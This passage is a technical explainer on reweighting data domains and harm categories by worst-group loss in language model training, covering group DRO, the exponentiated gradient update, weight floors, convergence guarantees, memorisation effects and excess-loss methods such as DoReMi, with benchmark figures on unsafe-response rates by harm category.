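# Reweighting data domains and harm categories by worst-group loss in language model training

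## Training mixtures and the harms that an average hides

Group-robust training methods set how much each part of a dataset counts while a machine-learning model learns from it. For a language model, these parts, or groups, can be sources of text, such as Wikipedia or computer code, or kinds of harmful request the model should learn to refuse, such as fraud or weapons. Ordinary training minimises the model's average error over all the data, but the model can do badly on a small group without raising that average much. Group-robust methods give more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. Developers can use them when a model first learns from large amounts of text and when it later learns to refuse dangerous requests.

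Rates of unsafe responses can differ widely between harm categories. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight language models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 3N E4B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6, LFM2-24B-A2B, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 2.5 7B) on 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. When the prompts asked plainly, the models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of prompts about violent crimes and 3.65% about indiscriminate weapons, but 17.71% about hate and 20.31% about sexual content. The average over the eleven categories was 11.08%, and few categories other than defamation had a rate close to it.

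A panel of language models scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it materially helped someone carry out the act. A response that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the second scale counted. A clear refusal scored 0 on both.

The resulting rates are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each category has only 192 responses (24 prompts, eight models), so a single response moves the rate by about half a percentage point. A rate of 1.56% is three unsafe responses, and 20.31% is 39. The prompts were also not randomly sampled. Maple and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve screening models, then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. Two reviewers picked the final 24 in each category.

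The panel also makes mistakes. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. The second error rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge with that rate would report at least that share of responses as unsafe in every category, and the highest category rate, with or without attacks, is 22.66%. The labelled responses came from a separate set of attacked prompts and were probably harder to judge than most. The gap between three unsafe responses and thirty-nine is still hard to explain as noise, but the order of the categories in the middle could easily change on a rerun.

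The team then reworded the same prompts using known jailbreak techniques, which are meant to get past a model's refusals. The overall rate rose to 18.65%, and the differences between categories became much smaller.

| Harm category | Unsafe, plain prompts (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | +14.20 |
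| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | +1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

Violent crimes and weapons, the two safest categories on plain prompts, deteriorated most under attack. Maple and colleagues attribute this to models refusing nearly all plain prompts in these categories, which leaves an attack more refusals to overturn. The least safe category also changed from sexual content to intellectual property. Each figure in the table is an average over eight quite different models. The three small models lost about 21 points of safety under attack, while three of the large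 ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacked prompts than to the plain ones.

Published safety scores often combine results like these into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations covering several kinds of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The index includes the second rate because a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest. Likewise, in training, if every group consists of harmful prompts, a model can reach an unsafe-response rate of zero in all of them by refusing every request.

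### What the model learns from

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Its next-token loss on a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens is

$$\ell_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x|} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. Pretraining lowers this loss over a very large body of text. The result is a model that continues text, which is some way from a model that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that, asked to complete a sentence about the American president in 2006, supplies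 the name and then runs on into scraps of unrelated web text.

Fine-tuning turns such a model into an assistant. In the first stage, as Lambert describes it, developers keep the next-token loss but train the model only on questions paired with good answers. In safety fine-tuning, some of the questions are harmful requests, and the good answers to them are refusals or safe alternatives.

Many developers add a stage that learns from comparisons. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, each example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, and the loss is

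$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy (a frozen copy of the model from which this stage begins), $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the starting policy. Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one, and the update is strongest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

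At every stage of training, the data are a mixture of groups. In pretraining, the groups are data domains, which developers define by source or topic. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for choosing such mixtures, uses The Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. About 24% of The Pile is web text, 9% is Wikipedia and 4% is code from GitHub. The smallest domain, a collection of philosophy papers, makes up 0.27%. These shares are the mixture weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. A training run can apply them by drawing examples from each group in proportion to its weight, or by drawing in some other proportion and multiplying each group's loss by its weight. Even in this simple case, someone has to decide where to draw the boundaries between domains, and the 24% for web text combines two domains that The Pile keeps separate.

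In safety training, the groups are harm categories, defined by the kind of harm a prompt asks for. *AILuminate* (2025), the MLCommons safety benchmark from which the jailbreak prompts came, has twelve categories and sets out for each what a response may contain and what makes it unacceptable. For instance, a response may describe how fraud happens but may not help anyone commit it. The benchmark includes fraud in non-violent crimes, together with arson, drug offences, labour trafficking and hacking. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which develops a safety-training method, likewise puts phishing, Ponzi schemes and human trafficking under one heading.

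Other developers use fewer, broader categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reduces the twelve AILuminate hazards to seven categories for a small classifier, partly because public training data on some hazards, including weapons and child sexual exploitation, were too scarce to support separate categories. A harm with little data can therefore lack its own group before any reweighting begins. Prompts and responses also do not always fit a single category. *AILuminate* assigns each prompt to one, but notes that the response may be unacceptable under a different category or under several.

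### Average loss and worst-group loss

Let there be $m$ groups, and let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on group $g$. If group $g$ has mixture weight $p_g$, ordinary training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{g=1}^m p_g L_g(\theta).$$

The weights here stay fixed, and in many datasets they reflect how much text of each kind someone collected. A group with 1% of the weight contributes 1% of its loss to the total. Training can leave that loss high whenever reducing the group's contribution would increase the other groups' contributions by slightly more.

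Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), in the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave it, replaces the fixed weights with the least favourable ones:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The simplex $\Delta_m$ is the set of all possible mixture weights for $m$ groups. For a given model, the inner maximum is its loss on the mixture where it performs worst. The outer minimum is taken over models, to find the one whose worst-case loss is lowest.

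The inner maximum always lands on the worst group. With the model fixed, the losses $L_g$ are just numbers and the sum is their weighted average. Take a little weight $\varepsilon$ away from a group with loss 0.7 and give it to a group with loss 1.9, and the sum goes up by $1.2\,\varepsilon$. The same move pays off until the group with the highest loss holds all the weight. No weighted average can exceed its largest term, so there is nothing further to gain. (If two groups tie for the highest loss, any split between them does equally well.) The objective is therefore the same as

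$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta),$$

which is the worst-group loss. The benchmark rates show the same arithmetic. A test with nine prompts about violent crimes for every one about sexual content would give an average unsafe-response rate of 3.4%, and the reverse proportion would give 18.4%. The highest figure that any mixture of the eleven categories can produce is 20.31%, from a test on sexual content alone.

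That last number is also a reason for caution about giving more weight to the category with the highest rate, because such a rule doesn't account for which harms matter most. *AILuminate* classes sexual content as a contextual hazard, one that some applications may want and others must exclude.

Suppose we compare the losses of two invented models on a safety dataset that is 50% fraud prompts, 30% hate prompts and 20% weapons prompts.

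| | Fraud (0.5) | Hate (0.3) | Weapons (0.2) | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Model B's average loss is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 1.0, the same as model A's, so the two tie under the ordinary training objective. The worst-group objective favors A by a wide margin. It would still favor A if B's loss fell by 0.1 in every group, although B would then have the better average (0.9 against 1.0). Whether accepting a worse average is justified depends on what a loss of 1.9 on weapons prompts means in practice.

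Sagawa and colleagues measured how group DRO affects average and worst-group accuracy in image and text classifiers. One task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with four groups formed from hair colour and gender. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group, and group DRO did not improve the worst-group figure. Both models had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and reweighting the groups made little difference. When a strong penalty stopped the models from fitting the data so closely, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO, compared with 37.8% under ordinary training, while average accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%. These are small classification problems, though, and very different from a chatbot's refusals.

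Developers could instead pick a better fixed mixture, such as the uniform mixture, which gives every group the same weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that it came close to group DRO on both image tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% without reweighting and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal weights don't account for how hard each group is to learn. They also prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local dips), the worst-group solution is among the best models for some fixed mixture, but finding that mixture requires solving the worst-group problem first. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the right fixed mixture may not exist for them.

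What the worst-group objective protects depends on how the groups are defined, what benchmark each group's loss is compared with, and how that loss is estimated. If fraud and weapons were merged into one category, Model B's loss on it would be about 1.04, which would hide the loss of 1.9 on weapons. If the groups were kept separate but the best achievable losses were 0.3 on fraud, 0.8 on hate and 1.8 on weapons, Model B would be within 0.1 of the best on weapons but 0.4 away on fraud, so fraud would be the group that needed weight. The loss has to be estimated from samples of each group, and next-token loss on a written refusal is only a proxy for how the model responds to a request. Even direct tests of behaviour can give different worst groups. Sexual content came last on the plain MLCommons prompts, while intellectual property came last on the attacked versions of the same prompts.

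## The online update that moves weight to the worst group

Training on the worst-group objective means minimizing over model parameters and maximizing over mixture weights at the same time. Researchers usually describe this as a two-player game in which the model changes its parameters $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$ and an adversary changes the weights $q_g$ to raise it. The adversary is only a formula in the training loop, so it doesn't require a second model.

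Against a fixed model, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group. This makes a poor training rule, because the model would train only on weapons prompts until fraud became the worst group, then only on fraud prompts, and so on. Sagawa and colleagues saw unstable training in some settings with an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at every step. Their own algorithm moves the weights only part of the way toward the worst group at each step.

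### One update and ten updates

The rule they use, the exponentiated gradient update, multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size $\eta$. It then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one again:

$$q_g^{(t+1)} = \frac{q_g^{(t)}\exp\!\big(\eta L_g(\theta_t)\big)}{\sum_{h=1}^m q_h^{(t)}\exp\!\big(\eta L_h(\theta_t)\big)}.$$

Suppose a safety dataset has three equally weighted harm categories, the model's losses on them are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the step size is 1.

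| | Fraud | Hate | Weapons | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Exponential of the loss | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.82 | |
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weight after one update | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Weight after ten updates, same losses | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

One update shifts the weights modestly. Ten updates bring the weighted loss close to 0.6, which is the worst-group loss.

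The model takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss between weight updates. In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, each iteration picks a group uniformly at random and draws an example from it. The algorithm raises that group's weight according to the example's loss, renormalises the weights, and then scales the model's gradient step by the group's new weight. Training time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

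The last row of the table assumes that the losses never change. Usually, training on weapons prompts would lower the weapons loss and slow the shift. But if the model can't improve on a group, for example because its text is inherently hard to predict, that group's loss doesn't fall and the group takes nearly all the weight for no gain. For such cases, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, suggest minimizing the average of the $k$ highest group losses instead, so that no group can hold more than $1/k$ of the weight. DoReMi deals with the same problem by comparing each loss with a reference model's.

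### Where the exponential comes from

The update is the exact solution to a small optimisation problem. The adversary maximises the weighted loss but pays a penalty for moving away from its current weights:

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\log\frac{q_g}{q_g^{(t)}}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another and equals zero when they match. To solve the problem, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to $q_g$ to zero:

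$$L_g - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{q_g}{q_g^{(t)}}+1\right)-\lambda = 0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\log q_g = \log q_g^{(t)} + \eta L_g + \text{constant}.$$

Taking exponentials gives $q_g \propto q_g^{(t)}\exp(\eta L_g)$, and normalising the weights removes the constant. Zhang and colleagues note that this is Hedge, a 1997 online learning algorithm, applied to a maximisation problem.

When the current weights are equal, the KL divergence is $\log m - H(q)$, where $H(q)=-\sum_g q_g\log q_g$ is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, so the first update amounts to maximising the weighted loss plus an entropy bonus of $H(q)/\eta$. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, give the value of that maximum:

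$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{g=1}^m \exp(\eta L_g).$$

This smooth approximation to the worst-group loss exceeds the true value by at most $(\log m)/\eta$. With three groups and $\eta=1$, that bound is 1.10, larger than any loss in the example. With $\eta=10$, the bound is 0.11, and the actual excess in the example is less than 0.01.

### Step size and memory

Applying the update repeatedly multiplies the exponentials together, so after $T$ updates

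$$q_g^{(T)} \propto q_g^{(0)}\exp\!\Big(\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_g(\theta_t)\Big).$$

The weights therefore depend on each group's accumulated loss. If the losses are constant, only the product of step size and number of updates matters, so ten updates at step size 0.1 give the same weights as one update at step size 1, namely 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43. One update at step size 5 gives 0.06, 0.17 and 0.77.

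Because the weights depend on accumulated losses, they also adjust slowly when the worst category changes. Suppose that after the ten updates in the table, the losses on weapons and fraud swap, to 0.1 on weapons and 0.6 on fraud. Fraud is now the worst category, but its weight takes ten more updates to equal that of weapons, at 0.42 each. A larger step size doesn't shorten this delay, since it scales up the old losses along with the new ones.

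### A floor on the weights

A uniform floor keeps every group in training. After each exponentiated gradient update, the algorithm mixes in a fraction $\gamma$ of the uniform mixture:

$$q_g \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,q_g + \frac{\gamma}{m}.$$

With $\gamma=0.3$ and three groups, no weight can fall below 0.1. The effect of this floor depends heavily on whether the next update starts from the weights before or after the floor is applied.

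| Weights after ten updates, same losses, step size 1 | Fraud | Hate | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Floor applied, next update starts from the unfloored weights | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Floor applied, next update starts from the floored weights | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Starting each update from the floored weights pulls them back towards equality every time, so they settle near 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55 however long the updates continue. It also reduces the influence of old losses. DoReMi floors its weights this way, with a much smaller uniform share. A paper that gives only the value of $\gamma$ omits whether each update starts from the floored weights, which changes the result.

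A floor changes the objective too. If the adversary can choose any mixture but training always blends in a fraction $\gamma$ of the uniform one, the worst case it can produce is

$$(1-\gamma)\max_g L_g + \gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^m L_g.$$

In the example this is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.52. The floor reduces protection for the worst group somewhat so that the other groups keep some weight.

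*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses a permanent penalty on the distance from equal weights instead of a hard floor. The exponentiated gradient update penalizes only the distance from the previous weights, so many small moves can eventually give one group nearly all the weight. A permanent penalty of strength 1 would hold the example's weights at 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43 as long as the losses stayed the same. However, no group would have a guaranteed minimum weight, and a large enough loss in one group could still push the other weights close to zero.

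Because the weights sum to one, raising the weight on weapons lowers the combined weight on fraud and hate. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) attribute some poor results with standard group DRO to this competition and to noisy loss estimates. They fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.91 points on the nine main labels.

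The alternative gives a multiplier of 1 to every group whose weight is at or below an equal share, and higher multipliers, up to a fixed ceiling, to harder groups. With a ceiling of 2 and a linear scale, the weights 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95 would become multipliers of 1, 1 and 1.92. Dividing by their sum gives effective shares of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, so the easier groups still fall below an equal share, but by far less than under the original weights. The full method raised average F1 by 1.08 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but it also smoothed the losses and replaced the exponentiated gradient update, so the gain can't be attributed to the multipliers alone.

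### What the convergence guarantee covers

For this game there is a proof that the two players approach the best worst-group loss, under strong assumptions. The loss must be convex in the model's parameters, the losses and gradients must have fixed upper limits, and the parameters must stay within a bounded convex set. Zhang and colleagues scale the losses to lie between 0 and 1 and draw one example from every group at each step. After $T$ steps, with suitable step sizes, the expected error is at most

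$$2\sqrt{\frac{10\,(D^2G^2+\ln m)}{T}},$$

where $D$ measures the size of the parameter set and $G$ is the limit on the gradients. The error here is at least as large as the gap between the returned model's worst-group loss and the lowest one possible. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The number of groups matters little to the number of steps, because it enters through a logarithm, but each step uses $m$ examples.

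Sagawa and colleagues had proved a similar bound for their algorithm, which uses one example per step, but with an extra factor of $m$ in front. Under their bound, reaching the same accuracy takes about $m$ times as many examples in total as under Zhang and colleagues' bound, or about twelve times as many with twelve harm categories. Both bounds are upper limits, so the difference in actual runs may be smaller.

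The guarantee applies to the average of the model's parameters over all the steps. The final model may be much worse. For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with a loss of $\theta$ on fraud and $1-\theta$ on weapons. The best worst-group loss is 0.5, at $\theta=0.5$. When weapons has more weight, training raises $\theta$, which eventually makes fraud the worse group. The weight then moves to fraud, and training lowers $\theta$ again. The parameter and the group weights can keep circling the balanced point without settling on it, while their averages approach it.

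The update also produces the adversary's average weights, which developers can reuse. DoReMi averages the weights from a small proxy model's run and trains a larger model on the resulting fixed mixture. In the three-category example, the average over the ten updates is 0.08 for fraud, 0.17 for hate and 0.75 for weapons, which is less extreme than the final weights. But training on good average weights doesn't always produce a good model. In the one-parameter case, the average weights approach one half each, and at those weights the weighted loss is 0.5 for every value of $\theta$, including values that fail completely on one group. Real losses are rarely this flat, but the guarantee doesn't cover a second model trained on the averaged mixture.

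Neural networks break the convexity assumption, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can give a bad one. Sagawa and colleagues instead kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most guarantees still cover only convex problems. Their own proof covers a single non-convex neuron, which is much simpler than a language model. It shows that, under conditions on the neuron's inputs, an algorithm can get within a constant factor of the best worst-group loss. Panaganti and colleagues, who train language models with reinforcement learning, treat the convex result as a design principle rather than a proof about their models.

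### Weighting the loss or changing the sample

Training can apply the adversary's weights by scaling each group's losses (loss weighting) or by changing how often each group is drawn (resampling). If a group makes up a fraction $f$ of the sampled data and should have weight $a$, loss weighting multiplies its losses by $a/f$, while resampling draws it with probability $a$. Both methods give the same average gradient.

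Loss weighting and resampling produce different amounts of gradient noise. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that a group's contribution to the mean squared gradient scales with $a^2/f$ under loss weighting and with $a$ under resampling, where $a$ is the group's target weight and $f$ is its share of the data. If weapons prompts are 1% of the data and should have half the weight, loss weighting multiplies each of their losses by 50. Most training steps then include few or no weapons prompts, and a few steps get a very large update from them.

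An and colleagues built a one-parameter problem with two minima in which one group supplied 10% of the samples but should have had 60% of the weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, loss weighting drove the parameter away from the better minimum even when it started nearby. This happened because, according to their stability formula, the expected squared distance near that minimum grows by 30% per step under loss weighting, whereas it shrinks by 45% under resampling. A smaller learning rate or larger batches would reduce this instability.

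Resampling has its own drawbacks. *XDoGE* (2025), which balances languages in pretraining, points out that if a language's sampling probability exceeds its share of the corpus, the model goes through the same text several times. In a set of 2,000 refusals with 20 about weapons, giving weapons half the draws would show the model each of those 20 about 50 times in every 2,000 draws. *DomainPilot* (2026) reports that changing the sampling from batch to batch also disrupts pipelines built to read data in order and can leave processors idle, whereas loss weighting adds almost no overhead. AutoMixAlign, a method for mixing alignment data, has one version that resamples and one that weights the loss.

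Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, argue that the amount of data a model sees from a group and the strength of that group's effect on each update should be set separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics loss, with the data unchanged, raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 31.40 to 32.27. Doubling the weight also raised both scores at a three-to-one mixture, so it did more than substitute for additional mathematics data. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, and the small MMLU gain could be noise, though the larger GSM8K gain is less likely to be.

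Li and colleagues' automatic rule gives less weight to domains with higher loss, the opposite of group DRO. It sets each domain's weight in proportion to one over the square root of its loss. In their run, mathematics ended with 2.41 times the weight of knowledge, which implies that the knowledge loss was nearly six times as high. Group DRO on the raw losses would have moved the weight to knowledge. Li and colleagues wanted good scores in all domains and were not trying to protect the worst group, but their result suggests that a high raw loss is not a reliable sign that a group needs more training.

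### When the model has memorised every group

A low training loss can also mislead, as in the classic 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Besides the tasks on hair colour and sentence pairs, they tested whether an image classifier could tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto water or land backgrounds, most of which matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The smallest groups in the other two tasks were also rare, with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 photographs and 1,521 of 206,175 sentence pairs.

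The models were a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. Both are small by current standards, but they could still fit almost every training example. The table gives worst-group accuracy for training runs that were not in the previous comparison of hair-colour models.

| Task and training | Training data: ordinary / group DRO (%) | Test data: ordinary / group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
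| Birds, standard training | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Birds, strong penalty on large parameters | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Birds, one pass over the data | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| Hair colour, one pass | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs, twenty passes | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Sentence pairs, three passes | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

On the sentence task, after twenty passes, both models had near-perfect training accuracy in every group and did almost equally poorly on new examples. After three passes, the groups still had different training losses, so the adversary could shift weight toward the groups with higher loss, and group DRO gained almost 12 points. The bird task is a partial exception. Group DRO did better there even when both models had fitted every image, although Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in their text. Perhaps the weights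 had shaped the model before it fitted the last few images.

Some of the largest gaps in the table are largely due to a weak baseline, because the penalty and the early stop made ordinary training much worse on the rare birds. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately, the worst-group accuracies on birds were 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for the uniform mixture and 91.4% for group DRO. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) later found a similarly small advantage for group DRO across several benchmarks. Cutting every group down to the same size scored 1.7 points below group DRO on average and ran seven times faster. Every method the paper tested needed validation data with group labels to choose its settings.

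Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that the weights can have no effect on the final model. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the examples perfectly, so any weighting that drives the training loss to zero produces the same model as ordinary training. They extended the result to very wide neural networks, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value. Regularisation lets the weights affect the final model only when it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably. The type of regularisation also matters, since early stopping helped Sagawa and colleagues' BERT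 model but a stronger parameter penalty did not.

Pretraining is less exposed to this problem, because ordinary text is never fully predictable and a model sees most of it only a few times. A small set of refusals is more like the bird photographs, because a model with billions of parameters can memorise a few hundred refusals in a handful of passes. Suppose the losses in the three-category example fall to 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006. Ten updates from equal weights then give weights of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, regardless of how the model would respond to a new weapons request. If the model memorises the refusals later in training, the weights stay roughly where they were when the losses vanished. Preference training has the same weakness, because the DPO loss also approaches zero once the model ranks every training pair correctly by a wide margin.

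Developers can stop training after a few passes, or compute the adversary's weights from losses on held-out prompts. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on birds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. With $C=1$, a category with 25 refusals would have 0.2 added to its loss and one with 2,500 would have 0.02 added, so the small category would keep gaining weight after the model had memorised both. By then, however, the gradients on its 25 examples would be close to zero, so a larger weight would hardly change the model.

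## Excess loss and the reference model

A high loss can mislead as well as a low one, because a group whose text is inherently hard to predict can receive most of the weight without improving the model. The usual remedy is to use each group's excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a separately trained reference model on the same data.

### The part of the loss that training can't remove

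If $P_g$ is the distribution of texts in group $g$, the expected loss of a model $p_\theta$ on a text from that group, summed over its tokens, splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] = H(P_g) + \mathrm{KL}(P_g\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

A group's cross-entropy loss is the entropy of its text, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the KL divergence between the text and the model's predictions. Training can lower only the KL divergence.

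Suppose one group consists of records of fair coin tosses and another of simple sums with their answers. No model can get an average loss below log 2, about 0.69, on the tosses. If the model's loss is 0.70 on tosses and 0.60 on answers, group DRO gives more weight to the tosses, even though the loss can fall by only about 0.01 there and by about 0.60 on the answers. Harm categories also differ in their lowest possible loss. It is close to zero for a fraud category in which nearly every good answer is the same stock sentence, and much higher for prompts about self-harm, because supportive replies can be worded in many ways.

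*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou et al., 2024) divides the loss into three parts. The Bayes error remains even for the best possible model, the approximation error comes from the limits of the chosen kind of model, and the estimation error is what better training of that kind of model could still remove. A small model may therefore have a high loss on a group because the text is noisy, because the model is too small, or because it has not learned the group yet, and giving the group more weight helps only in the last case.

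Choosing a model by its raw loss can give poor results even in a tiny problem. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, constructed a case with two candidate models and two data distributions, one noisier than the other. They measured regret, the gap between a model and the best candidate on a given distribution. Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss gave a worst-case regret of 0.21, while minimising worst-case regret directly gave 0.03. The second model is better in the worst case, but not on every distribution. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops algorithms for minimising worst-case regret and recommends this objective when the noise differs between groups.

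### From a bigram baseline to DoReMi

The lowest possible loss on real text is unknown, so a practical method must estimate it. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, did this with very simple models. They wanted to keep newswire text in the training data from worsening a language model's performance on restaurant reviews. A model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) of 32 on reviews. This rose to 43 when reviews made up 10% of the training data and news made up the rest. Every mixture contained the same 500,000 review sentences, so the increase came from the added news.

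Oren and colleagues' method automatically sorts sentences into ten topics and trains against the worst mixture of topics, with a limit on how far any topic can exceed its share of the data. It subtracts an estimate of each topic's entropy from that topic's loss. They estimated the entropy by fitting a separate bigram model to each topic. A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it.

A bigram model is a poor language model, so its loss is well above the true entropy. Oren and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter if the error is the same for every topic, because adding a constant to every group's loss doesn't change which group is worst. But the error may differ between topics. A bigram model ignores everything before the previous word, so it probably overestimates the entropy of text with long-range structure, such as computer code, by more than it does for short reviews.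 The trained model's loss on such text would then seem closer to the entropy than it is.

On the mixture with 10% reviews, the method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing about half of the increase caused by the news data. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news, the less predictable text, and performance on reviews suffered. Grouping sentences by topic mattered even more than the baseline. When any set of sentences could count as the worst group, perplexity went above 80, which Oren and colleagues attribute to worst-case sets of garbled sentences.

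Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, applied the same subtraction to individual examples. They subtract the loss of a small reference model trained on separate holdout data. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so the difference is small and the method skips it. The separate data matter because a reference model trained on the same examples could memorise the wrong labels, and the noise would then look learnable. On a set of a million clothing photographs from the web, the method reached its target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling, with a reference model that was only 62% accurate.

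### How DoReMi sets the weights

DoReMi combines excess loss with the exponentiated gradient update, but keeps only the domain weights and not the model trained to find them. Xie and colleagues first train a small reference model in the ordinary way on an initial mixture, such as the dataset's default one. They then train a proxy model of the same size from scratch while updating the domain weights. They use the average weights to draw a new dataset and train a large model on it, also in the ordinary way.

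The second step solves

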